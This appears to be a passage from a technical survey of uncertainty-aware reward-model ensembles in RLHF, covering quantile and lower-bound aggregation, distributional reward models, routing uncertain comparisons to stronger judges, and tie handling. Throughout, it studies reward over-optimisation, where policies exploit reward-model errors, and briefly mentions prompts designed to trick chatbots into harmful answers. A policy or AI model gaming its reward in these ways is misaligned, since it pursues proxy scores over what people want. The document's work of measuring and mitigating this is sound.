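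A developer can also explore without inflating the reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of 100 small heads only to choose which responses to compare. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm chose the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences varied most for labelling. A separate head supplied the reward for training the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, simulated by a larger reward model, the method performed as well as ordinary training with 200,000.

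This result is much better than Gleave and Irving's failed attempt at active learning in 2022. One likely reason is that the newer method chose among fresh responses from the current policy instead of a fixed pool of comparisons. Part of the tenfold saving also came from updating the reward model and policy continuously, which beat ordinary training even without using the ensemble's uncertainty.

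Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, prove that an ensemble can supply optimism without an explicit bonus. They work with losses, so an optimistic estimate is a low one. Their method splits the observations into separate batches, calculates a slightly reduced average for each, and takes a low quantile of these averages. Each reduced average has at least a 1 in 13 chance of being below the true mean, for any distribution of non-negative losses. With enough batches, at least 1 in 65 of the reduced averages are therefore very likely to be below the true mean, and the method uses the quantile at that level. For 95% confidence, it needs 78 batches and takes the second-lowest average. In problems with a limited number of states and actions, the resulting algorithm learns at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

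The same inequality gives a pessimistic estimate when rewards are non-negative. This provides some theoretical support for using a low quantile instead of the minimum, since the authors' earlier guarantee for the minimum covered only yes-or-no or symmetric outcomes. The result doesn't carry over directly to reward-model ensembles, which typically have about five members that learn from the same comparisons and never observe a reward directly.

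Too much pessimism during data collection can keep an agent from learning. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) tested fixed quantiles on RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. With six states, an agent using the 10% quantile stayed near the start. With ten states, agents using any of the three fixed quantiles did the same. An agent that became less pessimistic as it learned reached the large reward.

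### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, chosen so that the true value is probably above the bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why it is needed with an example of two options, one worth 1 and observed many times, the other worth 0 and observed once. If the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1, picking the higher average chooses the worse option about 16% of the time, however often the better one is observed. With 100 observations of the better option, subtracting two standard errors lowers its average by 0.2 and the other's by 2, which reduces the chance of a mistake to about 0.3%.

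The general guarantee has a short proof, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets out. Let R(a) be the true value of option a and L(a) its lower bound, and suppose that every bound holds. If a* is the best option and â is the one with the highest bound, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*)

The loss from choosing â, the response with the highest lower bound, is at most the gap between the best response's value and that response's lower bound. Uncertainty about poor responses doesn't weaken this guarantee, whereas choosing by an ordinary estimate can go wrong because of a large error on any response. But if the training data contain nothing like the best response, its lower bound will be very low and the guarantee will allow a large loss.

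Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply this to best-of-n with a single reward model. If φ is a response's feature vector, θ the learned weights and n the number of comparisons, the pessimistic score is

θ·φ − q√(φᵀS²φ/n)

where S² is a matrix estimated from the comparisons and q sets the confidence level. The square root is large for responses whose features the comparisons covered poorly, much like the spread from the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*. The team proves that the expected shortfall from the best candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that true reward is a linear function of known features, that the model of how reliably each annotator judges is also correct, and that the dataset is large.

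The guarantee needs a much larger q than an ordinary confidence interval does. A 95% interval for one response uses q = 1.96, but the proof requires a bound that holds for all the weights at once. The team's experiment had 2,048 weights, so q would have to be about √2,048, or 45. A penalty with q near 2 may still work well, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

In that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the selected answers. The pessimistic versions of four best-of-n methods did better than the originals in 17 of 20 comparisons. For plain best-of-n, the gains were between 0.7% and 2.2%. Pessimism did not prevent over-optimisation, though. With or without it, the average gold reward fell by about 50 points, from just under 300, as the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128.

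*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) proves a bound that applies to finite datasets and allows preferences to differ between users. The guarantee holds only if a few hidden factors describe how users' characteristics and responses interact. With 38 user features, 2,048 response features and three factors, the main term in the bound depends on 6,258 quantities instead of 77,824, which makes the bound about 3.5 times as tight.

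*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* also proves a guarantee for the minimum, which is that its ensemble of policies does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The theory assumes a finite list of prompts and responses. Under it, the best ensemble is the smallest one that is reliably pessimistic, because each extra member leaves less data for the others. For 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives 67 members, though two or three were enough in the experiments.

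Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, keep the reward unchanged but multiply the KL penalty by the variance of the reward estimate, so the policy moves less on responses whose reward is uncertain. They assume that each estimate equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under a closely related constraint, they compare their policy with one that ignores the variance, and prove that theirs is no more likely to end up worse than the starting model. This is partly because the comparison never allows their policy to move further than the other one.

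They also give a formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/(βσ²)), where r is the response's estimated reward and σ² the variance. The formula seems to leave out a term ν, calculated for each prompt, that must be subtracted from r to keep the probabilities summing to one. Without ν, adding a constant to every score would change the policy, even though the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

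Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 GPT-2 policies with each method, using ten reward heads on one frozen model. When scored by a larger reward model, the starting policy averaged 0.19, the variance-aware policies 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the ordinary ones 0.34 with a variance of 0.06. Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that their method is more stable and risk-averse. It was more stable, but if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the starting policy, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The variance-aware policies improved so little that their smaller spread didn't make them safer by the theorem's standard.

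### Choosing a rule and its strength

If people will label uncertain responses, the ensemble's disagreement is best used to choose which ones. If the reward models are frozen, some pessimism is usually sensible, and the right rule for combining scores depends on what the developer knows about the individual models.

| Situation | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Light optimisation, or many members with mostly independent errors | Mean | None |
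| About five members, one of which may be broken | 25% quantile | Ignores the single lowest score |
| One bad response could do great harm, and false alarms are cheap | Minimum | Grows with the number of members |
| Labelled examples of disagreement are available | Exact entropic formula | Choose β from the labels |
| Dozens of members, or a formula for the spread | Lower confidence bound | Start with one or two standard errors |

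To choose β from labels, the developer can collect responses that one member scores far below the others and check how often that member is right. In the example, B is worth −0.5 if member 5 is right and about 3.63 if it is broken. At β = 10, the effective reward of 2.65 implies a 24% chance that member 5 is right. The implied chance is about 40% at β = 2.2 and 63% at β = 1. If lone low scorers are right about 40% of the time in the labelled data, a β near 2 is reasonable for disagreements of this size. The chance implied by a given β changes with the size of the gap, so the developer should use typical gaps from the ensemble in question.

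Like λ, β depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, β must double too. The best degree of pessimism can also change during training. The developer needs more pessimism as optimisation continues, but can reduce it after collecting fresh labels on the policy's new responses.

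## Reading the distribution behind a score

The rules described so far use one score from each ensemble member. A single score cannot show whether people agree about a response, so a reward model may give the same score to an unremarkable answer and to one that half the raters love and half reject. A distributional reward model instead outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The spread of that distribution means something different from the spread between ensemble members' scores, and a developer who confuses the two may penalise the wrong responses.

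### What the shape can reveal

Suppose ten people rate each of four responses from 0 to 10.

| Response | Ratings | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Average of lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 4, eight 5s, 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Divided | five 1s, five 9s | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Occasional failure | 0, 2, eight 6s | 5 | 6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Occasional triumph | eight 4s, 8, 10 | 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

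All four responses have a mean rating of 5, although nobody gave the divided response a 5. The standard deviation distinguishes the first two responses but not the last two, whose distributions are mirror images. A variance penalty would penalise the last two equally, although only one of them gets any very low ratings. Their skew and low tails differ.

Two peaks in the distribution suggest that the raters assume different things about something the prompt doesn't specify, such as whether the reader is a beginner. A developer who works out what that is can specify it in the prompt, which is not possible if the ratings are simply noisy.

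An ordinary reward model does not represent these differences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of a distributional model, in which the difference between two responses' scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Because the scale is the same for every pair, the formula in effect treats all responses as equally divisive.

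### Spread within members and between them

An ensemble of distributional models has two kinds of spread. Each member predicts a mean and a variance for a response, and the members' means also differ from one another. If each member has equal weight, the law of total variance adds the two:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose five members score the divided response and an unfamiliar one.

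| | Members' means | Variance predicted by each member | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided response | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Unfamiliar response | −0.8, 0.6, 2.0, 3.4, 4.8 | 0.10 | 3.92 | 4.02 |

Both responses have the same overall mean and variance. For the divided response, nearly all the variance is within the members' predicted distributions, because each member predicts that people will disagree about the response. This is aleatoric uncertainty. For the unfamiliar response, nearly all the variance is between the members' predictions, which is epistemic uncertainty.

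The split is approximate in practice. The members' arbitrary prompt offsets inflate the second term unless the developer removes them first, and an error that all members share adds nothing to it. The first term is mostly aleatoric, but it also includes variation that a better model could explain. For example, a model whose features do not distinguish correct citations from invented ones may predict a wide spread of ratings for both.

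*RewardUQ* notes that under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's choice is random but the reward is a fixed number. All the disagreement between ordinary members therefore counts as epistemic. Developers can recover the aleatoric part by converting each member's scores for a pair of responses into a preference probability. If two members both predict 50%, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.25, all of it within the members. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the average and the total variance are unchanged, but only about 0.05 of the variance is within the members and about 0.20 is between them. This calculation uses score differences, so the prompt offsets cancel.

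*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines both kinds of estimate. *RewardUQ* lists it under both ensembles and models that predict a mean and a variance.

### Quantile regression and the Quantile Reward Model

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen quantile of its labels. Ordinary least-squares regression penalises errors in both directions equally, which leads it to predict the mean. Quantile regression uses a lopsided loss. For a label y and a prediction q at level τ,

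loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, or (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.1, a prediction that is 1 point too low adds 0.1 to the loss, and one that is 1 point too high adds 0.9. Suppose there are ratings for 100 similar responses, and 5 of them are below the current prediction. For each point by which the prediction rises, the loss grows by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and shrinks by 95 × 0.1 = 9.5, so training raises the prediction. The prediction stops rising at the 10% quantile, where 10 ratings are below it and both amounts are 9.

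Nicolai Dorka built the Quantile Reward Model (QRM) on this loss in 2024, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. It scores a response in three steps:

1. A frozen Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters turns the prompt and response into features.
2. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, safety and code style, 19 linear layers predict the quantiles from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. This gives 361 numbers.
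3. A gating network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at each level gives the final distribution.

The linear layers learn from absolute ratings, with up to 60,000 examples per attribute. The gating network learns from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the final distribution.

Dorka did not train on conflicting ratings of the same response, leaving that to future work. The predicted spread therefore mostly reflects how ratings vary between responses with similar features, which is not quite the same as how much people disagree about one response.

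QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. QRM was ahead in three of the four categories and behind on safety. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better, but a 0.4-point gap is weak evidence for that. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied QRM's features scored 83.6, so ArmoRM improves on it by nearly as much as QRM does, without using quantiles. RewardBench uses only the mean of QRM's distribution, so it does not test whether the distribution's shape is right.

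The shape matters in Dorka's second experiment, which trained one policy on the mean and another on the utility

E[−e^(−λr)]

where r is a reward drawn from the predicted distribution and a larger λ puts more emphasis on low rewards. With λ = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, raising a reward from 0 to 0.1 increases the utility by 0.39, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.004. For choosing between responses to one prompt, this utility gives the same ranking as the previous section's entropic formula with β = 1/λ.

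By the end of training, the risk-aware policy had higher estimated quantiles from the 5% to the 25% level, and both policies had similar mean rewards. Dorka concludes that the risk-aware policy produces fewer very poor responses. But these quantile estimates came from QRM, and the policy had been trained to raise them. A policy that had learned to exploit errors in QRM's low quantiles could show the same improvement. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human evaluation or a separate gold reward model.

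The risk-aware utility also gives little direct protection against over-optimisation. It penalises responses for which QRM predicts varied ratings, so an unfamiliar response that mistakenly gets a high, narrow distribution still receives its full reward.

### Averaging quantiles is not mixing distributions

Dorka calls QRM's final output a mixture distribution, but the equation for it averages quantiles. For example, if two attributes have equal weight, and one is certain to score 0 and the other is certain to score 1, a mixture would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Averaging quantiles instead gives the response a score of 0.5 with certainty, because every quantile of the first attribute is 0 and every quantile of the second is 1.

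Both versions have a mean of 0.5, so the choice between them does not affect QRM's RewardBench score. It does affect the risk-aware utility, which at λ = 1 is −0.61 for the averaged version and −0.68 for the mixture. QRM can still represent two peaks if the ratings for a single attribute have them, but it hides disagreement between attributes.

The right version depends on what the attributes represent. If every user cares about a weighted total of helpfulness and safety, a response that scores 0 on one and 1 on the other is worth 0.5 to all of them. If half the users care only about helpfulness and the other half only about safety, the mixture is correct. Averaging quantiles also assumes that high ratings on one attribute go with high ratings on the others. If the attributes vary independently, the weighted total has a narrower spread than the averaged quantiles imply.

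Mixing is the better choice for an ensemble of distributional reward models. For example, one member might predict a normal distribution with mean 0 and another a normal distribution with mean 4, both with variance 1.

| | Mean | Variance | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the quantiles | 2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Mixture | 2 | 5 | −1.28 |

Averaging removes the variance between members, which is the part that indicates a lack of data. The mixture keeps that part, so its variance of 5 is the total given by the law of total variance. Truncated quantile critics, the method for robots described earlier, forms this kind of mixture when it pools all its critics' estimates before dropping the highest.

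### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Most preference data contain no absolute ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed how to learn a distribution from comparisons alone. It addresses hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's income or the instructions they received.

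One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but other students would rather not. Suppose that mentioning the grant raises an answer's value by 10 points for the 20% of users with low incomes and lowers it by 1 point for the others. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 points on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on those comparisons scores the answer that mentions the grant 1.39 points lower.

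Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response in a comparison. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. This limit also applies to the mean of a distribution learned from comparisons.

Comparisons do carry some information about spread. A response that half the judges love and half reject will beat some excellent responses and lose to some poor ones. A response that everyone considers average will rarely do either, even if both win half their comparisons overall. The team's method, distributional preference learning (DPL), has two versions that use this information. The first predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and sets

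P(judge prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher, the probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. The second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two peaks. In the first version, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. An ensemble of such models would therefore need rescaling before a developer could combine the members' scores.

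The team tested DPL on a dataset from Anthropic in which judges chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The models' input did not show which criterion the judges had used. To detect this hidden context, the team calculated r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The second version showed the same pattern.

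They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each prompt, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer.

| Score, from a model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
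| The same model's 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with a list of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model's 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring with the 1% quantile of the second version cut the rate of such mistakes by nearly half compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The experiment ranked existing answers and did not train a policy.

The low quantile worked because the two instructions conflict on the harmful answers. In the Pell Grant example, a low quantile would make things worse. The low tail of scores for the answer that mentions the grant comes from the users who lose 1 point, so a cautious rule would leave the grant out, just as the ordinary reward model does.

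The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, introduced by Wangtao Sun and colleagues in 2025, takes a similar approach. As Hahami and colleagues describe it, the model generalises the Bradley-Terry formula to output a distribution of rewards, then penalises the policy for the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* places it among the models that predict a mean and a variance, and works out how normally distributed rewards change the Bradley-Terry formula. The variance flattens the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. With a mean difference of 1, the predicted preference probability is 73% if the rewards have no variance and about 62% if their variances add up to 8. Such a model can learn from contradictory labels by predicting more variance, whereas an ordinary model can only move the two scores closer together.

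A single normal distribution has only one peak. *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of several normal distributions, with different components capturing conflicting preferences, and uses the components' variances to measure reliability during optimisation. But a single model learns all these numbers from the same labels, and its variance may stay small on a response unlike anything in the training data. Separately trained ensemble members are meant to detect such responses.

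### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer, such as the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, estimates epistemic uncertainty without training an ensemble. Its spread is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's feature vector. The matrix H is the sum, over all training pairs, of the pair's feature difference multiplied by its own transpose, plus a constant λ on the diagonal that represents the prior belief that the weights are small.

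In a simplified case with two independent features and λ = 1, 99 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and none differ in the second. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 and 1. A response with feature values (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with values (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1. The full formula gives more weight to pairs with similar scores, but *RewardUQ* omits these weights because recalculating them after every update takes a lot of computation.

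Hahami and colleagues find this construction especially attractive because it gives normally distributed rewards, which makes their variance penalty exact. It also needs only one pass through the network and one multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. But the features remain fixed, so the method, like several linear heads on one backbone, does not capture uncertainty about them.

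*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) puts both kinds of uncertainty in one model. It treats the features as random to represent ambiguity in people's preferences, and the last layer's weights as random to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

### Whether spread predicts error

Penalties and warnings based on the spread of scores are useful only if wider spread goes with larger errors. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between spread and error in ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model.

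*RewardUQ* reports results that look better for newer models. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the upper and lower bounds on those probabilities were wrong by less than 1 point. However, the measure for the bounds penalises them only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. The result shows that the bounds were rarely too narrow on average, but not that they were widest on the comparisons the model got wrong.

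Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 comparisons. The model takes two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary offset of separate scores. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. This layer outputs a raw difference g and an uncertainty u of at least 1, and the predicted difference is g/u. If g is 2, the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is preferred is 88% at u = 1 and 81% at u = 1.4.

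The team sorted the comparisons in two benchmarks by u and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on data like the training set. The correlation was highly significant on both benchmarks, but with 2,985 and 11,943 comparisons, even a modest correlation would be. A better test of its practical value is how results change when another judge decides the uncertain cases.

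### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A language model that reasons before giving a verdict is often more accurate than a reward model but much slower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge that uses little compute should identify when it needs further guidance, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty. It warns that judges built from general-purpose language models are not automatically well calibrated.

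Xu and colleagues sent the comparisons on which their reward model was most uncertain to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged about a quarter of the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Uncertain quarter sent | Random quarter sent | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
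| RewardBench | 87.3% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 achieved two thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. On RM-Bench it achieved only 43%, compared with 27% for random selection. RM-Bench includes comparisons in which the worse answer is designed to have the more appealing style. On the hardest of these, the reward model's accuracy was 44.9%, below chance. Even after DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 44% of the whole benchmark, accuracy on the hardest comparisons was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The reward model evidently made many of its style errors with low uncertainty.

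The uncertain cases also took longer to judge. On RewardBench, 719 uncertain comparisons took 540 seconds in total, while 719 random ones took 361. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy in about the same time. Judging 1,270 random comparisons took 541 seconds and gave an accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 90.6% for the 719 uncertain ones.

The team then used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it judged about the same number chosen at random. These gains are small, and on the MT-Bench benchmark, one of the versions that chose comparisons at random tied for the best score.

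Xu and colleagues send a comparison to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, only when epistemic uncertainty is high, because even a better judge can't find a right answer when people are evenly split between two responses. The equivalent rule for an ensemble is to send the pairs on which the members' predicted preferences vary most, rather than those whose average prediction is near 50%. DeepSeek-R1 can also declare a tie, which the system converts into a reward difference of zero.

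### Treating near-equal scores as ties

Small differences between scores are a separate problem, because a policy can learn from them even when they mean nothing. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who did not win, at −18.8.

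The researchers replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get scores within that tolerance. A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still almost never give equal scores to equally good responses. In their simplest theoretical model, where the noise is just too small to change the order of unequal responses, the average of the two measures is at most 5/6 for any tolerance, but sorting scores into groups with well-placed thresholds raises it to 1.

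To find such groups in practice, the team runs the reward model four times on each response with random parts of the network switched off, and measures the spread of the scores. It treats the scores as independent and normally distributed, and puts two responses in the same group only if

P(|rᵢ − rⱼ| < Δ) > p*

where Δ is the largest difference that counts as a tie and p* is the required probability. Every pair within a group must pass this test. The groups then receive whole-number rewards in order of their average scores.

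This rule creates fewer ties when the model is less certain, because it requires confidence that two responses are close. For Skywork, the team set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, responses up to 7.6 points apart can share a group. If both have a standard deviation of 6, even responses with identical scores cannot, because the probability that the true difference is below 10 is only 76%. The team also found that using more than four runs did not improve performance, so the fixed Δ may account for most of the rule's effect.

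Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach with a hypothesis test. They assume that two responses have equal rewards and reject this only if the estimated difference is large relative to its uncertainty. More uncertainty leads to more ties, which seems safer if the aim is to stop a policy learning from noise. For an ensemble, the developer should test each member's difference between the two scores, not compare the spread of scores for each response. If five members score one response at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each scores the other 0.5 higher, the ranges overlap almost entirely, yet all five members agree that the second response is better.

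Viswanathan and colleagues tested their method on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, which has questions with several correct answers. For one reward model, GRM, grouping raised specificity from 41% to 79% and lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42% to 53% and discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. Averaging the four runs without grouping did not help. However, the runs were noisy versions of one model, so this is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained members.

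Grouping looks harmful on the benchmark's own scoring, with GRM's total falling from 67.7 to 45.1. *RewardBench 2* (2025) bases part of that score on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, so a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as a failure. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best and worst correct ones.

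Training results are a better test. In one experiment, 20% of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedging words such as "possibly", and the rest favoured following instructions correctly. The policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly often and became less accurate. Grouping limited both effects.

The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on four published reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 benchmark results by more than one standard deviation. The team counts no significant losses, but this understates the harm. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. This loss was not statistically significant because one run had collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. Grouping increased training time by about 15%.

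Ties are also a problem in GRPO, because if every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *IdeaReward* (2026), which evaluates research ideas, also treats ties as a defect. Language-model judges restricted to whole-number ratings often gave identical scores in more than 40% to 60% of its comparisons, while its own reward models did so in about 1% or fewer.

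A low tie rate is an advantage only if the small differences are real. Developers can check this by asking people to compare pairs of responses with nearly equal scores. If people agree with the reward model about half the time, treating those pairs as ties loses no useful information. If they agree much more often, the tolerance for ties is too wide.

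## Selecting answers and training policies with the combined score

A developer can use an ensemble's combined score to choose among finished responses or to train a policy. In most experiments, ensembles have beaten the average single reward model at both. Results differ on which aggregation rule is best. The choice seems to matter little under light optimisation and more when a policy trains for a long time against weak reward models.

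### Where the scores and the KL penalty come in

Best-of-n with an ensemble takes five steps:

1. Sample n responses to the prompt from the policy.
2. Score every response with every member.
3. Put the members' scores on one scale, for example by centring each member's scores for the prompt.
4. Combine the scores for each response using the aggregation rule.
5. Return the response with the highest combined score.

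With five members and 64 responses, step 2 produces 320 scores. The five scores for each response must be combined before a response is selected. A vote among the members' top-scoring responses might produce no majority, because separately pretrained members usually give their highest scores to different responses. There is no KL penalty, because n already limits how far the selected responses can move from the policy's usual ones.

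Reinforcement learning repeats a similar loop thousands of times:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and have the current policy respond to them.
2. Score every finished response with every member. The members themselves stay frozen.
3. Put the scores on one scale and combine them into one number per response.
4. Subtract the KL penalty from this number.
5. Update the policy to make high-reward responses more likely.

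The developer can subtract the KL penalty before or after combining the scores and get the same result, because lowering every member's score by the same amount lowers the mean, any quantile, or the mean minus a penalty for spread by that amount too. The penalty's coefficient β must suit the scale of the scores. If a response's log-probability is 30 higher under the policy than under the starting model, the penalty is 0.3 at β = 0.01 and 6 at β = 0.2. Halving every score would double the relative weight of either penalty.

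GRPO implementations often put the KL penalty in the training loss instead, after standardising the rewards within each group. The penalty's relative weight then varies between prompts, because standardising magnifies the reward differences in groups where they are small.

An overrated response also does extra damage in GRPO, because each response's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 1.5 and 6, but the last should have scored 1. The group's mean is about 2.4 and its standard deviation 2.1, so the best response, which scored 1.5, has an advantage of −0.42 and training makes it less likely. If a cautious aggregation rule cuts the 6 to 1, that response's advantage becomes 1.73. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also describes how unreliable high scores push good responses towards or below the group's mean.

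### The first experiments, with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first tests in 2023, using the proxy-and-gold design. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The team also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped at random, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. Each ensemble had five members.

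For best-of-n, they went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Generating and scoring these responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. They did not need fresh samples for every value of n. Instead, they sorted one large set of N responses by proxy score and calculated the average gold score of the winner in a random subset of n. The response in position i, counting from the lowest score, wins with probability

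C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top response wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth. A developer with a stronger judge can use the same calculation to find the n at which best-of-n starts to over-optimise.

With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher, although the paper's abstract gives 70%. The minimum and the variance penalty (with λ = 0.5) showed no over-optimisation with either set of labels, but the mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

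Win rates are easier to interpret than percentages of a reward model's score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's choice 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Using an ensemble therefore gave a moderate gain, and over-optimisation hurt the mean very little even at 12,500 samples.

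The choice of rule mattered more in PPO. The next table shows win rates against single reward models for two other sizes, again with noisy labels.

| Reward-model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest ensemble members, a policy trained on the mean score was no better than one trained on a single reward model. The PPO figures are less certain, because they varied by about 3 percentage points depending on which single model was the baseline.

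Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its gold reward. In the main comparison with noisy labels, single models scored best with a coefficient of 0.01, even though they over-optimised. Using the KL penalty alone to prevent over-optimisation therefore lowered gold reward more than the remaining over-optimisation did.

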